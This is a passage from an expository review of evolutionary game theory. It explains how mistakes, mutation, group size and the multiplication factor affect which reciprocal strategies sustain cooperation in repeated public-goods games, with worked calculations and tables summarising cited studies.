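Nowak explains that cooperation usually ends when reciprocators drift towards strategies that are too lenient. In large populations, but not small ones, mutation can maintain a diverse mix of strategies that slows the drift to ALLC (always cooperate).

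With 1,000 players and β = 100, the population was cooperative more than 90 per cent of the time at mutation rates from 0.0003 to 0.04. At rates above about 0.05, it spent nearly all its time at intermediate payoffs, neither mostly cooperating nor mostly defecting.

Under very strong selection (β = 10,000), a population of 100 was cooperative at most about 15 per cent of the time, whatever the mutation rate, because it could rarely leave defection by chance.

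Larger populations helped cooperation at every size Nowak tested. At a cost of 0.99 and β = 10, cooperation failed below about 2,500 players but reached 91 per cent with 100,000. The proof that defectors win in large populations does not apply to these runs because it assumes that mutations are rare. The mutation rate here was 10/Z, which adds about ten new strategies in every generation, however large the population, too many for mutation to count as rare in the proof.

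In these donation games, the average payoff as a share of the maximum equals the rate of cooperation, so Nowak's figures measure how common cooperation is, but not how many of the cooperators are reciprocators. The evidence that most of them are is indirect. Cooperation would not have lasted as long as it did if ALLC players had become numerous enough for defectors to exploit.

### What carries over to larger groups

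The protection that defectors give reciprocators in pairs can fail in groups. In the worked example, four pTFT players and one defector all average 0 in an endless game. If an ALLC player replaces one of the pTFT players, the other three see someone contributing in every round and each contribute half the time in the long run, so the group receives an average of 2.5 contributions per round. The ALLC player then earns 0.5, the pTFT players 1 each and the defector 1.5.

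The ALLC player earns less than anyone else in the group, but more than a pTFT player would have earned in its place. In general, the ALLC player earns c(r/2 − 1), which is positive whenever r exceeds 2. Most pTFT players who meet a defector are in groups without an ALLC player and earn 0 there, so ALLC can spread. This cannot happen in a pair, because r must be below 2 for the game to be a dilemma and there is no third player whose contributions an ALLC player could revive.

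By the same calculation, ALLC has an advantage in a large population with very few defectors until it makes up about 54 per cent of the non-defectors. Defectors start to spread when that share reaches 59 per cent, and in a finite population chance could easily raise it that far. Frequent mutation could thus make ALLC players a slight majority of contributors in the same example where rare mutation leaves them outnumbered 36 to 1.

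The outcome depends on the reciprocal rule and on r. If r is below 2, a rare ALLC player earns less than pTFT in groups with one defector, as in pairs. Threshold reciprocators with M of at least 2 also do better than ALLC when defectors are present. Once the group has missed the threshold, an ALLC player cannot restart contributions and earns 0.4 per round less than a reciprocator would in the same position. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* (Murase and Baek, 2020) presents a rule that earns more than ALLC even when all the other members are ALLC players.

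Few simulations of groups include regular mutation, and those that do also differ from the worked example in other ways. *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation* (Otsubo, Kido and Mori, 2026) simulated groups of 3 to 16 players, with 250 groups in each population. Players could contribute any fraction of the maximum, and conditional cooperators adjusted to each other until their contributions settled. In one set of simulations, the group benefit rose steeply around a threshold instead of increasing evenly with each contribution. Conditional cooperators then made up about 96 per cent of the population in groups of four. ALLC was not the most common strategy at any group size or steepness tested.

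In groups of 12, however, ALLC players made up about 23 per cent of the population while the average contribution was 56 per cent of the maximum, so they supplied about two fifths of all contributions. Most of the other players followed a hump-shaped strategy, which matches others' contributions up to a point and then contributes less as others contribute more. Otsubo and colleagues show that ALLC can persist alongside such players when the benefit depends on a threshold, because one ALLC player can be enough to reach it. This gives unconditional contribution a payoff advantage that it lacks in the three-strategy chain.

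Frequent mutation can also weaken reciprocity that relies on reputation. In *Indirect reciprocity in the public goods game with collective reputations* (2023), players judge whole groups by their members' reputations. At a mutation rate of 0.05, constant invasions by ALLC and ALLD made the reciprocal rules more vulnerable. Direct reciprocity in groups may respond differently because its players don't need reputations. However, neither Tkadlec and colleagues nor Nowak tested this in groups of more than two.

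## How mistakes decide which reciprocal rule survives

The calculations for groups have so far assumed that players always follow their strategy. Under this assumption, once the defectors have gone, reciprocators who start by contributing all behave alike, whatever their rule, because they never see a defection. If one player defects by mistake, the others respond according to their rules. Some ignore the defection, some retaliate briefly, and some never contribute again. The way players respond to mistakes under a rule therefore affects what they earn and whether others copy them.

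### One accidental defection

Suppose five players all use the same rule and contribute in round 1. In round 2, one of them defects by accident, and nobody makes another mistake. The table shows how many players contribute in each round.

| Everyone's rule | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, M = 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold, M = 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
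| pTFT | 5 | 4 | 4 on average | 4 on average | 4 on average |
| AoN | 5 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

When one player in a group of five strict threshold reciprocators (M = 5) fails to contribute by mistake, all five stop contributing, including the player who made the mistake, because each needs to see five contributions and sees only four. They start again only if all five contribute by mistake in the same round. With an error rate of ε = 0.01, that happens on average once in ten billion rounds.

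In the pTFT group, the player who defected saw all four others contribute, so it is certain to contribute in round 3. Each of the others saw three of its four co-players contribute, so it contributes with probability 0.75. The expected number of contributions in round 3 is therefore 1 + 4 × 0.75 = 4, the same as in round 2. The expected number always equals the previous round's number, because each contribution raises the probability that each of the four other members contributes next by a quarter. The actual number goes up and down by chance until it reaches five or zero, where it stays. Since the average remains at four, the group ends in full contribution with probability 4/5 and in full defection with probability 1/5.

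All-or-None (AoN) players contribute only after a round in which everyone acted alike. Round 2 was mixed, so they all defect in round 3. That round is unanimous, so they all contribute in round 4. The mistake reduces the group's total payoff by 2 in round 2 and 10 in round 3, but doesn't affect later rounds.

With repeated mistakes, these differences add up. The next table gives the percentage of possible contributions that members make, with n = 5. "25 rounds" means a continuation probability of w = 0.96.

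| Everyone's rule | ε = 0.01, 25 rounds | ε = 0.05, 25 rounds | ε = 0.01, endless game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, M = 5 | 46% | 19% | 1% |
| Threshold, M = 4 | 97% | 63% | 1% |
| Threshold, M = 3 | 99% | 93% | 50% |
| pTFT | 83% | 63% | 50% |
| AoN | 94% | 75% | 94% |

A group with M = 4 keeps cooperating after a single mistake but not after two in the same round, which happen about once in 1,000 rounds. Such double mistakes rarely matter in a game of 25 rounds, but they eventually end cooperation in an endless one. In a pTFT group, accidental contributions restart cooperation as often as accidental defections stop it, so players contribute half the time in an endless game, however rare mistakes are. AoN is the only rule in the table that does equally well in short and long games.

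However, a rule can die out even when players who share it contribute a lot. Groups with M = 3 contribute most in games of 25 rounds, but they also tolerate two free riders.

### Why unconditional contributors can or cannot spread

Without mistakes, ALLC earns the same as reciprocators, so it can replace any of these rules by neutral drift. Mistakes make their payoffs differ. The table gives payoffs per round for the worked example (n = 5, r = 3, c = 1) with 25 rounds and ε = 0.01. The middle column shows what reciprocators earn in a group of only reciprocators, and the last column shows what an ALLC player earns in a group with four reciprocators.

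| Reciprocal rule | Reciprocator | ALLC |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, M = 5 | 0.921 | 0.709 |
| Threshold, M = 4 | 1.935 | 1.926 |
| pTFT | 1.662 | 1.903 |
| AoN | 1.888 | 0.831 |

ALLC has an advantage among pTFT players. Its steady contributions keep the others contributing after a mistake, and it gains more from the extra contributions than it gives up. Selection therefore speeds up ALLC's replacement of pTFT.

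An ALLC player does badly in a group with four AoN players. After any mistake, the AoN players defect while the ALLC player contributes. Because that round is mixed, the AoN players defect again in the next one, and the pattern repeats. The ALLC player loses 0.4 in each of these rounds, and the others gain 0.6 each. With ε = 0.01, this lasts about 100 rounds on average, unless the game ends first. It stops when the ALLC player defects by mistake, because everyone has then defected, and AoN players contribute after a unanimous round. Pinheiro and colleagues give this exploitation as the reason AoN, unlike generalised versions of tit-for-tat, resists invasion by ALLC through drift.

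Choi and Huhh (2021), in *Behavioral Mistakes Support Cooperation in an N-Person Repeated Public Goods Game*, make a similar argument for threshold rules. They show two ways in which mistakes can protect cooperation as well as threaten it. Earlier work had treated mistakes mainly as a threat because they trigger retaliation.

First, mistakes put more tolerant reciprocators at a disadvantage in a population of the strictest ones. Without mistakes, both earn the same. After a mistake, the strict players stop contributing, while a tolerant player contributes once more, alone, and loses 0.4 in the worked example. With mistakes, strict reciprocity is evolutionarily stable, which means that any rare alternative earns strictly less, provided that mistakes are rare enough and the game is likely enough to continue.

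Second, mistakes make it harder to exploit tolerant reciprocators. Without mistakes, a defector grouped with four players who tolerate one defection earns 2.4 per round, while players in fully contributing groups earn 2. But the defector is already the one defection the group tolerates, so a single accidental defection by another player ends contribution for good. With ε = 0.01 and 25 rounds, the defector averages about 1.2 per round. Tolerant players in groups without defectors average about 1.9, because they keep contributing after a round with one mistake.

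The second effect requires mistakes to be common enough to end contribution before a defector has gained much. Under Choi and Huhh's condition, in the worked example with 25 rounds, players who tolerate one defection resist defectors only if the error rate, ε, is above about 0.2 per cent. This threshold rises to 4 per cent for players who tolerate two defections and 14 per cent for those who tolerate three. The highest error rate at which a rule remains stable also rises with tolerance. Choi and Huhh therefore suggest that the error rate helps determine which of the many possible cooperative outcomes a population can sustain.

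The proof shows stability against rare alternatives in a very large population, but the protection can be too weak to matter in a small one. With M = 4, an ALLC player earns only 0.009 less per round than the reciprocators, which hardly slows drift in a population of 100 with β = 1. The model also assumes that only attempts to contribute can fail, since defecting requires no action. A group that has stopped contributing can therefore never restart by accident, which makes no practical difference for strict thresholds but would matter for pTFT.

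### How All-or-None emerged

These comparisons involve a few hand-picked rules. Pinheiro and colleagues instead let all rules compete that respond to the number of contributors in the previous round. They write each strategy as a string of n + 2 bits, where 1 means contribute and 0 means defect. After the bit for the opening round, the strings for a group of five, in order from 0 to 5 contributions in the previous round, are:

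- ALLD: 000000
- ALLC: 111111
- threshold reciprocator with M = 4: 000011
- AoN: 100001

The number of strategies grows from 16 in pairs to 4,096 in groups of ten. The population has 100 players, with β = 1, w = 0.96, ε = 0.05 and rare mutation. Pinheiro and colleagues calculated the share of time that the population spends at each strategy, and from this the share of time that each bit is 1. They call a bit dominant if it has the same value at least three quarters of the time.

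For every group size from two to ten, the dominant bits matched AoN. Players mostly contributed after rounds in which everyone or no one had contributed, and tended to defect after mixed rounds. In larger groups, fewer of the middle bits were dominant, which Pinheiro and colleagues attribute to the larger number of mistakes per round. Among whole strategies, AoN or a close variant was the most common for a wide range of parameters, even without mistakes. Simulations with more frequent mutation agreed with these calculations over a wide range of mutation rates.

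For groups of five, they also varied the error rate:

- Up to ε = 0.2, the population continued to favour contributing after both kinds of unanimous round.
- Between 0.01 and 0.1, selection favoured defection after mixed rounds, especially those with one contributor or one defector. These are the rounds that a single mistake produces, so the response to them decides how quickly a group recovers.
- Above 0.1, unanimous rounds became less likely and the successful strategies more tolerant, with fewer outcomes after which players defected.

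AoN thus emerged from a large set of alternatives, so this result is much stronger evidence than a contest between three strategies. But the setting was favourable. Pinheiro and colleagues fixed r/n at 0.85, so a player loses only 0.15 of each unit it contributes, compared with 0.4 in the worked example. Fixing r/n also means that r rises from 1.7 in pairs to 8.5 in groups of ten, so the result does not show that AoN would do as well in large groups if r stayed the same. In groups of five without mistakes, they did find high contribution levels for r = 2, 3 and 4 as long as the game lasted many rounds.

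### The barrier against defectors

AoN players recover quickly from mistakes because they resume contributing after a single round of defection. But they also do this when the group contains an ALLD player, so they contribute in round 1, defect in round 2, contribute in round 3 and so on. They lose 0.4 in every second round, whereas a strict threshold reciprocator would lose 0.4 once and then stop contributing.

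Pinheiro and colleagues found that AoN and ALLD form a coordination game, in which AoN spreads only once enough players use it. This threshold is lower when r is higher, and in long games other parameters hardly affect it. Whether AoN players contribute or defect in the first round also makes little difference.

For a very large population without mistakes, the size of the barrier follows from the payoffs. In an endless game, reciprocating costs an AoN player c(1 − r/n)/2 per round if at least one co-player defects. If all co-players use AoN, the player earns (r − 1)c per round, whereas a defector in its place would earn half of rc(n − 1)/n. Gains and losses cancel when the share x of AoN players satisfies

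xⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − r/n)/(r − 1).

In groups of five with r = 3, the right-hand side is 0.2 and the barrier is 67 per cent. With 25 rounds, the barrier is 68 per cent, more than twice the 30 per cent that strict threshold reciprocators need. The barrier falls to 51 per cent for r = 4 and rises to 89 per cent for r = 2.

A single AoN player therefore has little chance of taking over a population of 100 defectors. With 25 rounds, no mistakes, β = 1 and payoffs per round, the fixation formula gives a probability of about 3 in 10 million for r = 3. Even for r/n = 0.85, the probability is only 0.0007, below the neutral value of 0.01. So the high levels of contribution that Pinheiro and colleagues report must depend partly on other strategies. Threshold reciprocators with M = 4 or 5, for example, replace defectors more easily, and without mistakes AoN can then replace those reciprocators by drift.

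### How many unanimous rounds to wait for

AoN players could deter defectors more strongly by waiting longer before they contribute again. Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2017), in *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity*, studied such rules for groups of any size. Instead of choosing a rule and testing it, they started from three properties that a robust cooperative strategy should have:

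- Players continue to contribute after everyone has contributed.
- A group whose members all use the strategy returns to full contribution within a fixed number of rounds after a mistake.
- A player who contributed while someone else defected responds by defecting for at least K rounds.

They proved that any strategy with all three properties is equivalent to one in which players contribute only if each of the last K rounds was unanimous. AoN is the case where K = 1, and in two-player games it is the same as win-stay, lose-shift.

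A player who defects once in a group of such players gains c(1 − r/n) in that round and then misses out on (r − 1)c in each of the next K rounds. Defecting does not pay if

K ≥ (1 − r/n)/(r − 1).

For r = 3 and n = 5, the right-hand side is 0.2, so one round of retaliation is enough. For r = 1.2 it is 3.8, so players must wait for four unanimous rounds. When the condition holds, no alternative strategy earns more against such a group, even if it uses chance or a longer memory. Some strategies can still earn the same in an endless game, for instance by deviating for a limited number of rounds, so drift remains possible. Hilbe and colleagues show that such ties disappear if later rounds count slightly less than earlier ones and K is large enough.

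Waiting longer has a price when players make mistakes. Zhang, Wu and Wang (2024), in *Adaptive coordination promotes collective cooperation in repeated social dilemmas*, derived how often members contribute in an endless game if they all wait for K unanimous rounds:

ε + (1 − 2ε)[(1 − ε)ⁿ + εⁿ]ᴷ.

All members have seen the same rounds, so they always intend to do the same thing. A round is therefore unanimous if nobody makes a mistake, which has probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, or if everybody does, which has probability εⁿ. The last K rounds were all unanimous with probability ((1 − ε)ⁿ + εⁿ)ᴷ. If they were, each member contributes with probability 1 − ε. Otherwise, each contributes only by mistake, with probability ε.

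In groups of five with ε = 0.01, members contribute 94 per cent of the time for K = 1 and 85 per cent for K = 3. With ε = 0.05 and K = 1, they contribute 75 per cent of the time in groups of five and 59 per cent in groups of ten, where four rounds in ten contain at least one mistake.

The next table shows the drawbacks and benefits of longer waiting for n = 5 and r = 3 in an endless game. The last two columns, which assume no mistakes, give the payoff per round of a lone defector among four such players and the share of the population that these players must exceed to spread among defectors.

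| K | Contribution, ε = 0.01 | Contribution, ε = 0.05 | Lone defector earns | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 75% | 1.20 | 67% |
| 2 | 90% | 59% | 0.80 | 56% |
| 3 | 85% | 47% | 0.60 | 51% |
| 5 | 77% | 30% | 0.40 | 45% |
| 10 | 60% | 12% | 0.22 | 38% |

Raising K from 1 to 3 halves the defector's payoff and lowers the barrier considerably. It also reduces contributions by a tenth when mistakes are rare, and by more than a third when ε = 0.05.

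Evolutionary simulations of this trade-off mostly concern pairs. Hilbe and colleagues compared players who remember one round with those who remember two, in games where players pay a cost to give their partner a benefit. With two rounds of memory, cooperation rose sharply once the benefit exceeded 1.5 times the cost, the point at which K = 2 becomes stable. With one round, substantial cooperation required a benefit more than twice the cost. They also checked all 65,536 deterministic strategies with two rounds of memory, using an error rate of 0.01. Only 11 were both stable and fully cooperative among themselves. Four were equivalent to K = 2, four to K = 1, and the other three were delayed versions of K = 1.

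Their simulations of the public goods game included only players with one round of memory, and all-or-none strategies again prevailed. A general proof therefore supports the advantage of longer waiting in groups, but the evolutionary evidence for it comes from pairs.

Zhang and colleagues let pairs of players with every K from 1 to 50 compete in a population of 100, with ε = 0.01 and β = 1. The most common value was 16, far more than players would need to deter defectors in that game, because players who wait longer exploit those who wait less. When a K = 1 player meets a K = 2 player, the first resumes cooperation one round too early after a mistake, so the second sees another mixed round and keeps defecting. With payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, the K = 1 player averages 1.35 and the K = 2 player 2.97. Very large values of K fail because their players cooperate too little with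 each other.

The number 16 would not apply to larger groups. When ε = 0.01, players with K = 16 cooperate 72 per cent of the time in pairs but would contribute only 45 per cent of the time in groups of five.

### Faster ways back to contribution

Several newer rules try to combine strong retaliation with quick recovery by using more information about the past. A simpler alternative would be to forgive at random. Hilbe and colleagues point out that in two-player games, a player who always returns cooperation and forgives a defection with probability 1/(K + 1) deters defectors as well as one who waits for K unanimous rounds. But ALLC can replace these generous players, and defectors can then invade.

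#### Punishing only the culprit

Murase and Baek designed a "friendly rivalry" strategy, in which players aim for full contribution but never let a co-player earn more than they do in the long run. Players track how often each member has defected since the last round of full contribution. The players with the most defections contribute while the others defect, until everyone is level. Players also keep contributing after full contribution, resume contributing if all but one member contributed, and defect in all other cases.

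If one of five such players defects by accident, it contributes alone in the next round while the other four defect. Everyone contributes in the round after that. Over the first two rounds, the player who made the mistake earns 2.4 − 0.4 = 2, and each of the others earns 1.4 + 0.6 = 2. In an AoN group, that player would have earned 2.4 and the others 1.4 each. Under friendly rivalry, a player therefore gains no advantage over the others by defecting on purpose and passing it off as a mistake, and the group as a whole loses less than under AoN.

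Players must know who did what. In a group of n players, they must also remember 2n − 1 rounds, or nine in a group of five, so that up to n − 1 mistakes in close succession cannot end contribution permanently. With an error rate of 0.0001, groups of two, three and four contributed fully with probabilities of 0.999, 0.997 and 0.978.

Murase and Baek ran evolutionary simulations for groups of two and three. In groups of three, friendly rivals dominated all 64 deterministic strategies with one round of memory, for every population size and benefit tested. In a population of ten, none of five million random mutants with the same memory length had a better than neutral chance of replacing them. A proof shows that no mutant can have a better than neutral chance in pairs, but it does not extend to larger groups. In groups of n players, friendly rivals can repeatedly exploit players who wait for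 K unanimous rounds if K is below 2n − 2, which means any K up to 7 in groups of five.

Friendly rivals defend against ALLC more slowly than AoN does. They start to exploit ALLC players permanently only after the same friendly rival defects by accident n times in a row, which has a probability of one in ten billion for n = 5 and ε = 0.01.

#### Tolerating a mistake once trust exists

Zhang and colleagues propose a rule they call adaptive coordination. Players first wait for K unanimous rounds, as before, and then contribute. After t more unanimous rounds, they tolerate one mixed round and keep contributing, but they need another t unanimous rounds before they tolerate the next one.

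In groups of five with ε = 0.01, K = 3 and t = 2, their formula gives a contribution rate of 97 per cent, compared with 85 per cent without the tolerance. They also report rates above 75 per cent in groups of up to 200, for K = 5 and t = 1. The high rates in large groups depend on mistakes being extremely rare. In a group of 200, the formula gives 76 per cent if ε = 0.001, but only about 1 per cent if ε = 0.01, because almost nine rounds in ten then contain a mistake.

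In these group results, every player uses the rule, and the evolutionary contests involved only pairs. When adaptive coordination competed with 1,296 strategies that remember one round, it held the population more than 99 per cent of the time under rare mutation. None of those strategies could exploit its tolerance by defecting whenever trust was high, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a player who tracked the same history could.

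#### Counting agreement over the whole game

A mistake during the waiting period sends AoN players back to the start. In *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) soften this with a strategy called CORE, which keeps a running score. The score rises by one after each round in which both players act alike, and players cooperate once it reaches a threshold. If their actions differ, the score falls by one, or drops to zero if it was at the threshold.

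A mistake on the way up sets CORE players back only one step, so they cooperate more than AoN players whose K equals the CORE threshold. CORE players with different thresholds can also cooperate with each other, whereas AoN players with different values of K mostly cannot. CORE is an equilibrium if the threshold is at least the cost divided by the difference between benefit and cost. For example, if the benefit is 1.2 times the cost, the threshold must be at least 5.

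At that benefit, Zhang and colleagues found that adding CORE with a threshold of 8 or more to the full set of 65,536 deterministic strategies with two rounds of memory greatly increased cooperation. CORE also outperformed more than 200 strategies from a public software library when the benefit was at least 1.4 times the cost. All these contests were between two players. In an extension to three players, CORE could still support cooperation, but unanimous rounds become rarer with each additional member, so its advantage in larger groups is uncertain.

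*Conditional cooperation with longer memory* also studies pairs, but with rules that respond to defection more gradually. Glynatsi and colleagues consider players who count how often the partner cooperated in the last few rounds. To keep the partner from gaining by defecting, a player must lower its probability of cooperating by at least a fixed amount for each defection it remembers. With three rounds of memory and a benefit of twice the cost, that amount is one sixth.

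| Rule | What players must track | Behaviour in groups | Evolutionary competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AoN, K = 1 | Whether the last round was unanimous | Formula for any size | Groups of 2 to 10 |
| AoN, K above 1 | Number of unanimous rounds in a row | Formula and stability proof for any size | Pairs |
| Friendly rivalry | Each member's defections over 2n − 1 rounds | Checked for 2 to 4 players | Groups of 2 and 3 |
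| Adaptive coordination | Number of unanimous rounds in a row | Formula for any size | Pairs |
| CORE | A running score of agreement | Extension to 3 players | Pairs |

AoN with K = 1 has the strongest evidence of evolving in larger groups, although most of the newer rules recover from mistakes more efficiently or resist exploitation better. Friendly rivals, for example, would exploit AoN players in groups of five, but none of these studies had the two compete at that size.

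## Why large groups are harder to sustain by reciprocity

Larger groups make more mistakes, so rules that quickly restore cooperation in a group of five can permanently fail to restore it in a group of 50. But reciprocity weakens in larger groups even when nobody makes mistakes. Players can respond to a free rider only through the shared pool, and each contribution they withhold lowers the free rider's payoff by rc/n, which shrinks as n grows if r stays the same. The extortionate and generous rules that helped cooperation become established belong to a family simple enough that one can work out when this response becomes too weak.

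### Rules that fix a relation between payoffs

A player with a zero-determinant strategy adjusts its behaviour after every round according to

change in the probability of contributing = φ × [s × own payoff + (1 − s)l − average payoff of the others].

The payoffs are those of the last round, and the positive number φ sets how strongly the player reacts to them. The change starts from 1 if the player contributed in that round and from 0 if it defected. When the others earned more than the formula allows, the player becomes less likely to contribute, which lowers their payoffs and raises its own.

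A probability cannot keep rising or falling, so over a long game its changes must average out to zero, and so must the bracket. The payoffs then satisfy the relation introduced earlier, with slope s and baseline l, whatever the other players do. Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2014), in *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas*, proved this for groups of any size. With φ = 1 and c = 1, the relation is off by at most 0.04 per round in a 25-round game.

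ALLD, pTFT and ALLC all belong to the family. In the worked example (n = 5, r = 3, c = 1), the baselines and slopes are:

| Strategy | Baseline l | Slope s |
|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 0 | 0.58 |
| Extortionate | 0 | between 0.58 and 1 |
| pTFT | has no effect | 1 |
| Generous | 2 | between 0.58 and 1 |
| ALLC | 2 | 0.58 |

An ALLD player gets 0.6 from every contribution that someone else makes, while the other four players gain 0.35 each on average, or 58 per cent as much. This ratio is the slope, which for both ALLD and ALLC is 1 − n/((n − 1)r). No single player can enforce a lower slope with either baseline, so ALLD is the harshest form of extortion and ALLC the most lenient form of generosity. Threshold reciprocators are outside the family because their response jumps at the threshold instead of rising evenly with the number of contributors. AoN is also outside it in groups of three or more,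 for a similar reason.

A single player can enforce fewer payoff relations as the group grows. For example, Pan, Hao and colleagues (2015) found in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game* that one player can fix the total payoff of all the others only if the group or the multiplication factor, r, is small. With r = 2, the group can have at most four members.

### When generous players can no longer contain a defector

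Suppose a defector joins n − 1 generous players with the same slope s. If everyone contributed, each would earn (r − 1)c. Let G be the amount by which each generous player falls short of that payoff, and D the amount by which the defector does. Each generous player makes sure that its co-players fall short by sG on average. Its co-players are the other n − 2 generous players and the defector, so

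(n − 2)G + D = (n − 1)sG, or D = [1 − (n − 1)(1 − s)]G.

In a pair, the bracket equals s, so the defector loses almost as much as its partner when s is close to 1. Each additional member lowers the bracket by 1 − s. Once it is negative, the defector earns more than it would under full cooperation. That happens when

n > (2 − s)/(1 − s),

the condition that Hilbe and colleagues derived in 2015. For s = 0.8, the limit is a group of six. The payoffs per round below are for r = 2 and c = 1, where full cooperation pays 1:

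| Group size n | Bracket | Lone defector earns | Each generous co-player earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 7 | −0.2 | 1.11 | 0.46 |
| 8 | −0.4 | 1.20 | 0.51 |

Generous players always earn less than a defector in their own group, but in a large population most generous players are in groups without a defector and earn 1. Defectors therefore spread only if they earn more than 1.

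Generosity fails in larger groups because it applies to the co-players' average loss. With s = 0.8, a generous player lets its co-players lose, on average, 20 per cent less than it does. The other generous players lose as much as it does, so the whole reduction goes to the defector. In a group of eight with one defector, the defector receives the reduction that each of the seven generous players allows for seven co-players.

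To resist defectors, generous players need a slope of at least 1 − 1/(n − 1), which is 0.75 in groups of five, 0.86 in groups of eight and 0.95 in groups of 20. Hilbe and colleagues (2014) prove that a generous rule that meets this condition is a Nash equilibrium, so no player can earn more by switching alone to another strategy, however complicated.

pTFT has a slope of 1 and meets the condition at every size, but its players cannot repair mistakes. Generous players can, though more slowly the closer their slope is to 1. With φ = 1/c, the expected number of defections shrinks in each round by a factor of 1 − (1 − s)(r − 1). One accidental defection therefore leads to 1/((1 − s)(r − 1)) defections in total, including the accident itself. Under the most generous rule that still resists defectors, this total is (n − 1)/(r − 1). With r = 2, one accident causes four defections in a group of five,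 seven in a group of eight and 19 in a group of 20. Players in large groups thus have to choose between a rule that defectors can exploit and one under which every mistake is expensive.

### What the simulations found

Hilbe and colleagues tested these conclusions by letting ALLD, ALLC, pTFT, one extortionate rule and one generous rule compete in endless games. The extortionate and generous rules both had a slope of 0.8. The population had 100 players, with r = 2, β = 10 and μ = 0.001. Generous players were the most common type in groups of fewer than six, and defectors and extortioners prevailed in larger groups. This group-size limit matches the formula. At n = 6, a lone defector earns exactly 1, but the average generous player earns 0.97 because some generous players share the defector's group.

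Other simulations tested how much one player can influence a group. A single group played repeatedly, with one member keeping the same strategy while the others occasionally tried another of the five and tended to keep it if it gave them a higher payoff. In small groups, a fixed player who used pTFT, the generous strategy or the extortionate strategy led the others to adopt cooperative strategies, and pTFT gave the fixed player the highest payoff. In groups of eight, the others chose much the same strategies whichever one the fixed player used, except that ALLC led them to defect.

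Five strategies are a narrow test, so Hilbe and colleagues then allowed every memory-one strategy. Such a strategy consists of 2n probabilities of contributing, one for each combination of whether the player contributed in the last round and how many co-players did. Each simulation started with defectors and introduced ten million random mutants one at a time, with Z = 100, β = 1 and r = 2.4. The average payoff was close to the maximum of 1.4 in small groups and much lower in large ones.

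To see which strategies were responsible, they recorded how often the population was near each strategy, meaning among the 1 per cent of memory-one strategies most similar to it. A strategy that selection neither favours nor opposes would score 1 per cent. AoN scored more than 20 per cent in groups of fewer than five and 12 per cent in groups of seven. Selection still favoured AoN in groups of seven, but ALLD and extortion had become more successful. These scores may understate AoN's decline because a strategy for seven players has 14 probabilities, compared with four for pairs, so the most similar 1 per cent includes strategies that resemble AoN less closely.

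Stewart and Plotkin (2016), in *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation*, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They measured the share of cooperative strategies that can resist every less cooperative mutant, and did the same for strategies that lead to permanent defection. Populations keep drifting between the two kinds, and these shares determine how long they spend at each. With r fixed, larger groups made resistant strategies less common among the cooperative ones and more common among the defecting ones.

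Larger populations made cooperation easier to sustain. For any group size, some cooperative strategies can resist replacement by other strategies if the population is large enough. Longer memory also helped, mainly in small groups, because it lets players punish rare defections more effectively. When memory itself could evolve in a population of ten, it lengthened and cooperation spread in games between pairs. In games among all ten players, memory reached only about two rounds and defection remained dominant. That comparison exaggerates the effect of group size, though, because the group of ten was the whole population, which is the worst case for cooperation under Stewart and Plotkin's formulas.

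### Why All-or-None did well in groups of ten

These results seem to conflict with those of Pinheiro and colleagues, who found that AoN-like behaviour prevailed at every group size from two to ten. The studies made different assumptions:

| Study | As groups grow | Strategies | Effect of larger groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbe and colleagues, five rules | r stays at 2 | Five zero-determinant rules | Selfish rules replace generous ones |
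| Hilbe and colleagues, memory-one | r stays at 2.4 | Any 2n probabilities | Payoffs fall and AoN becomes less common |
| Stewart and Plotkin | r stays fixed | Any probabilities, one or more rounds of memory | Fewer cooperative strategies are resistant |
| Pinheiro and colleagues | r/n stays at 0.85 | All yes-or-no responses to the number of contributors | AoN pattern persists |

Hilbe and colleagues attribute the difference to r/n, the multiplication factor divided by the group size. If r is fixed, the temptation to withhold a contribution c, which equals c(1 − r/n), grows with the group. If r/n is fixed at 0.85, the temptation stays the same, but r has to rise fivefold, from 1.7 in pairs to 8.5 in groups of ten.

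The formulas for endless games show how much this matters. The following calculations are illustrations and do not come from either study:

| | n = 5, r = 2.4 | n = 10, r = 2.4 | n = 5, r = 4.25 | n = 10, r = 8.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the generous slopes that resists defectors | 48% | 24% | 85% | 85% |
| Defections per mistake under the most generous resistant rule | 2.9 | 6.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
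| Share of the population AoN needs to spread among defectors | 78% | 93% | 46% | 65% |

In the first row, the range of slopes available to a single generous player narrows as groups grow. The part of that range that resists defectors also narrows, and is exactly r/n of the whole. Generous rules therefore do worse in larger groups if r is fixed, but hardly any worse if r/n is fixed. A rule such as s = 0.8 still fails in groups of more than six in both cases, because the condition it fails does not depend on r.

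AoN has a different weakness. Once everyone uses it, all members respond to any defection at once, so the response is not diluted in a larger group. By the earlier condition for K = 1, one round of retaliation deters defectors at any group size if r is at least 2. The difficulty is in becoming common enough. By the equal-weight condition of Gokhale and Traulsen, AoN replaces ALLD more easily than ALLD replaces AoN only if

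n < 2r − 1.

With r = 2.4, this condition holds in groups of up to three. With r = 0.85n, it holds in groups of two or more. In the worked example, with n = 5 and r = 3, the two sides are equal, so neither strategy has an advantage.

The choice between r and r/n thus explains why AoN declines in one study and persists in the other, but another difference also matters. In Pinheiro and colleagues' setting, AoN depended partly on other strategies that displace defectors more easily.

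Their set of strategies makes such help readily available. In groups of five, it contains only 128 strategies, and two of these are AoN with different first moves, so on average one mutant in 64 is an AoN player. When mutants draw each probability at random, as in the memory-one simulations, an exact AoN player practically never appears. Even in groups of three, only one mutant in a million has all six probabilities within 0.1 of AoN's, and in groups of seven only one in 100 trillion comes that close.

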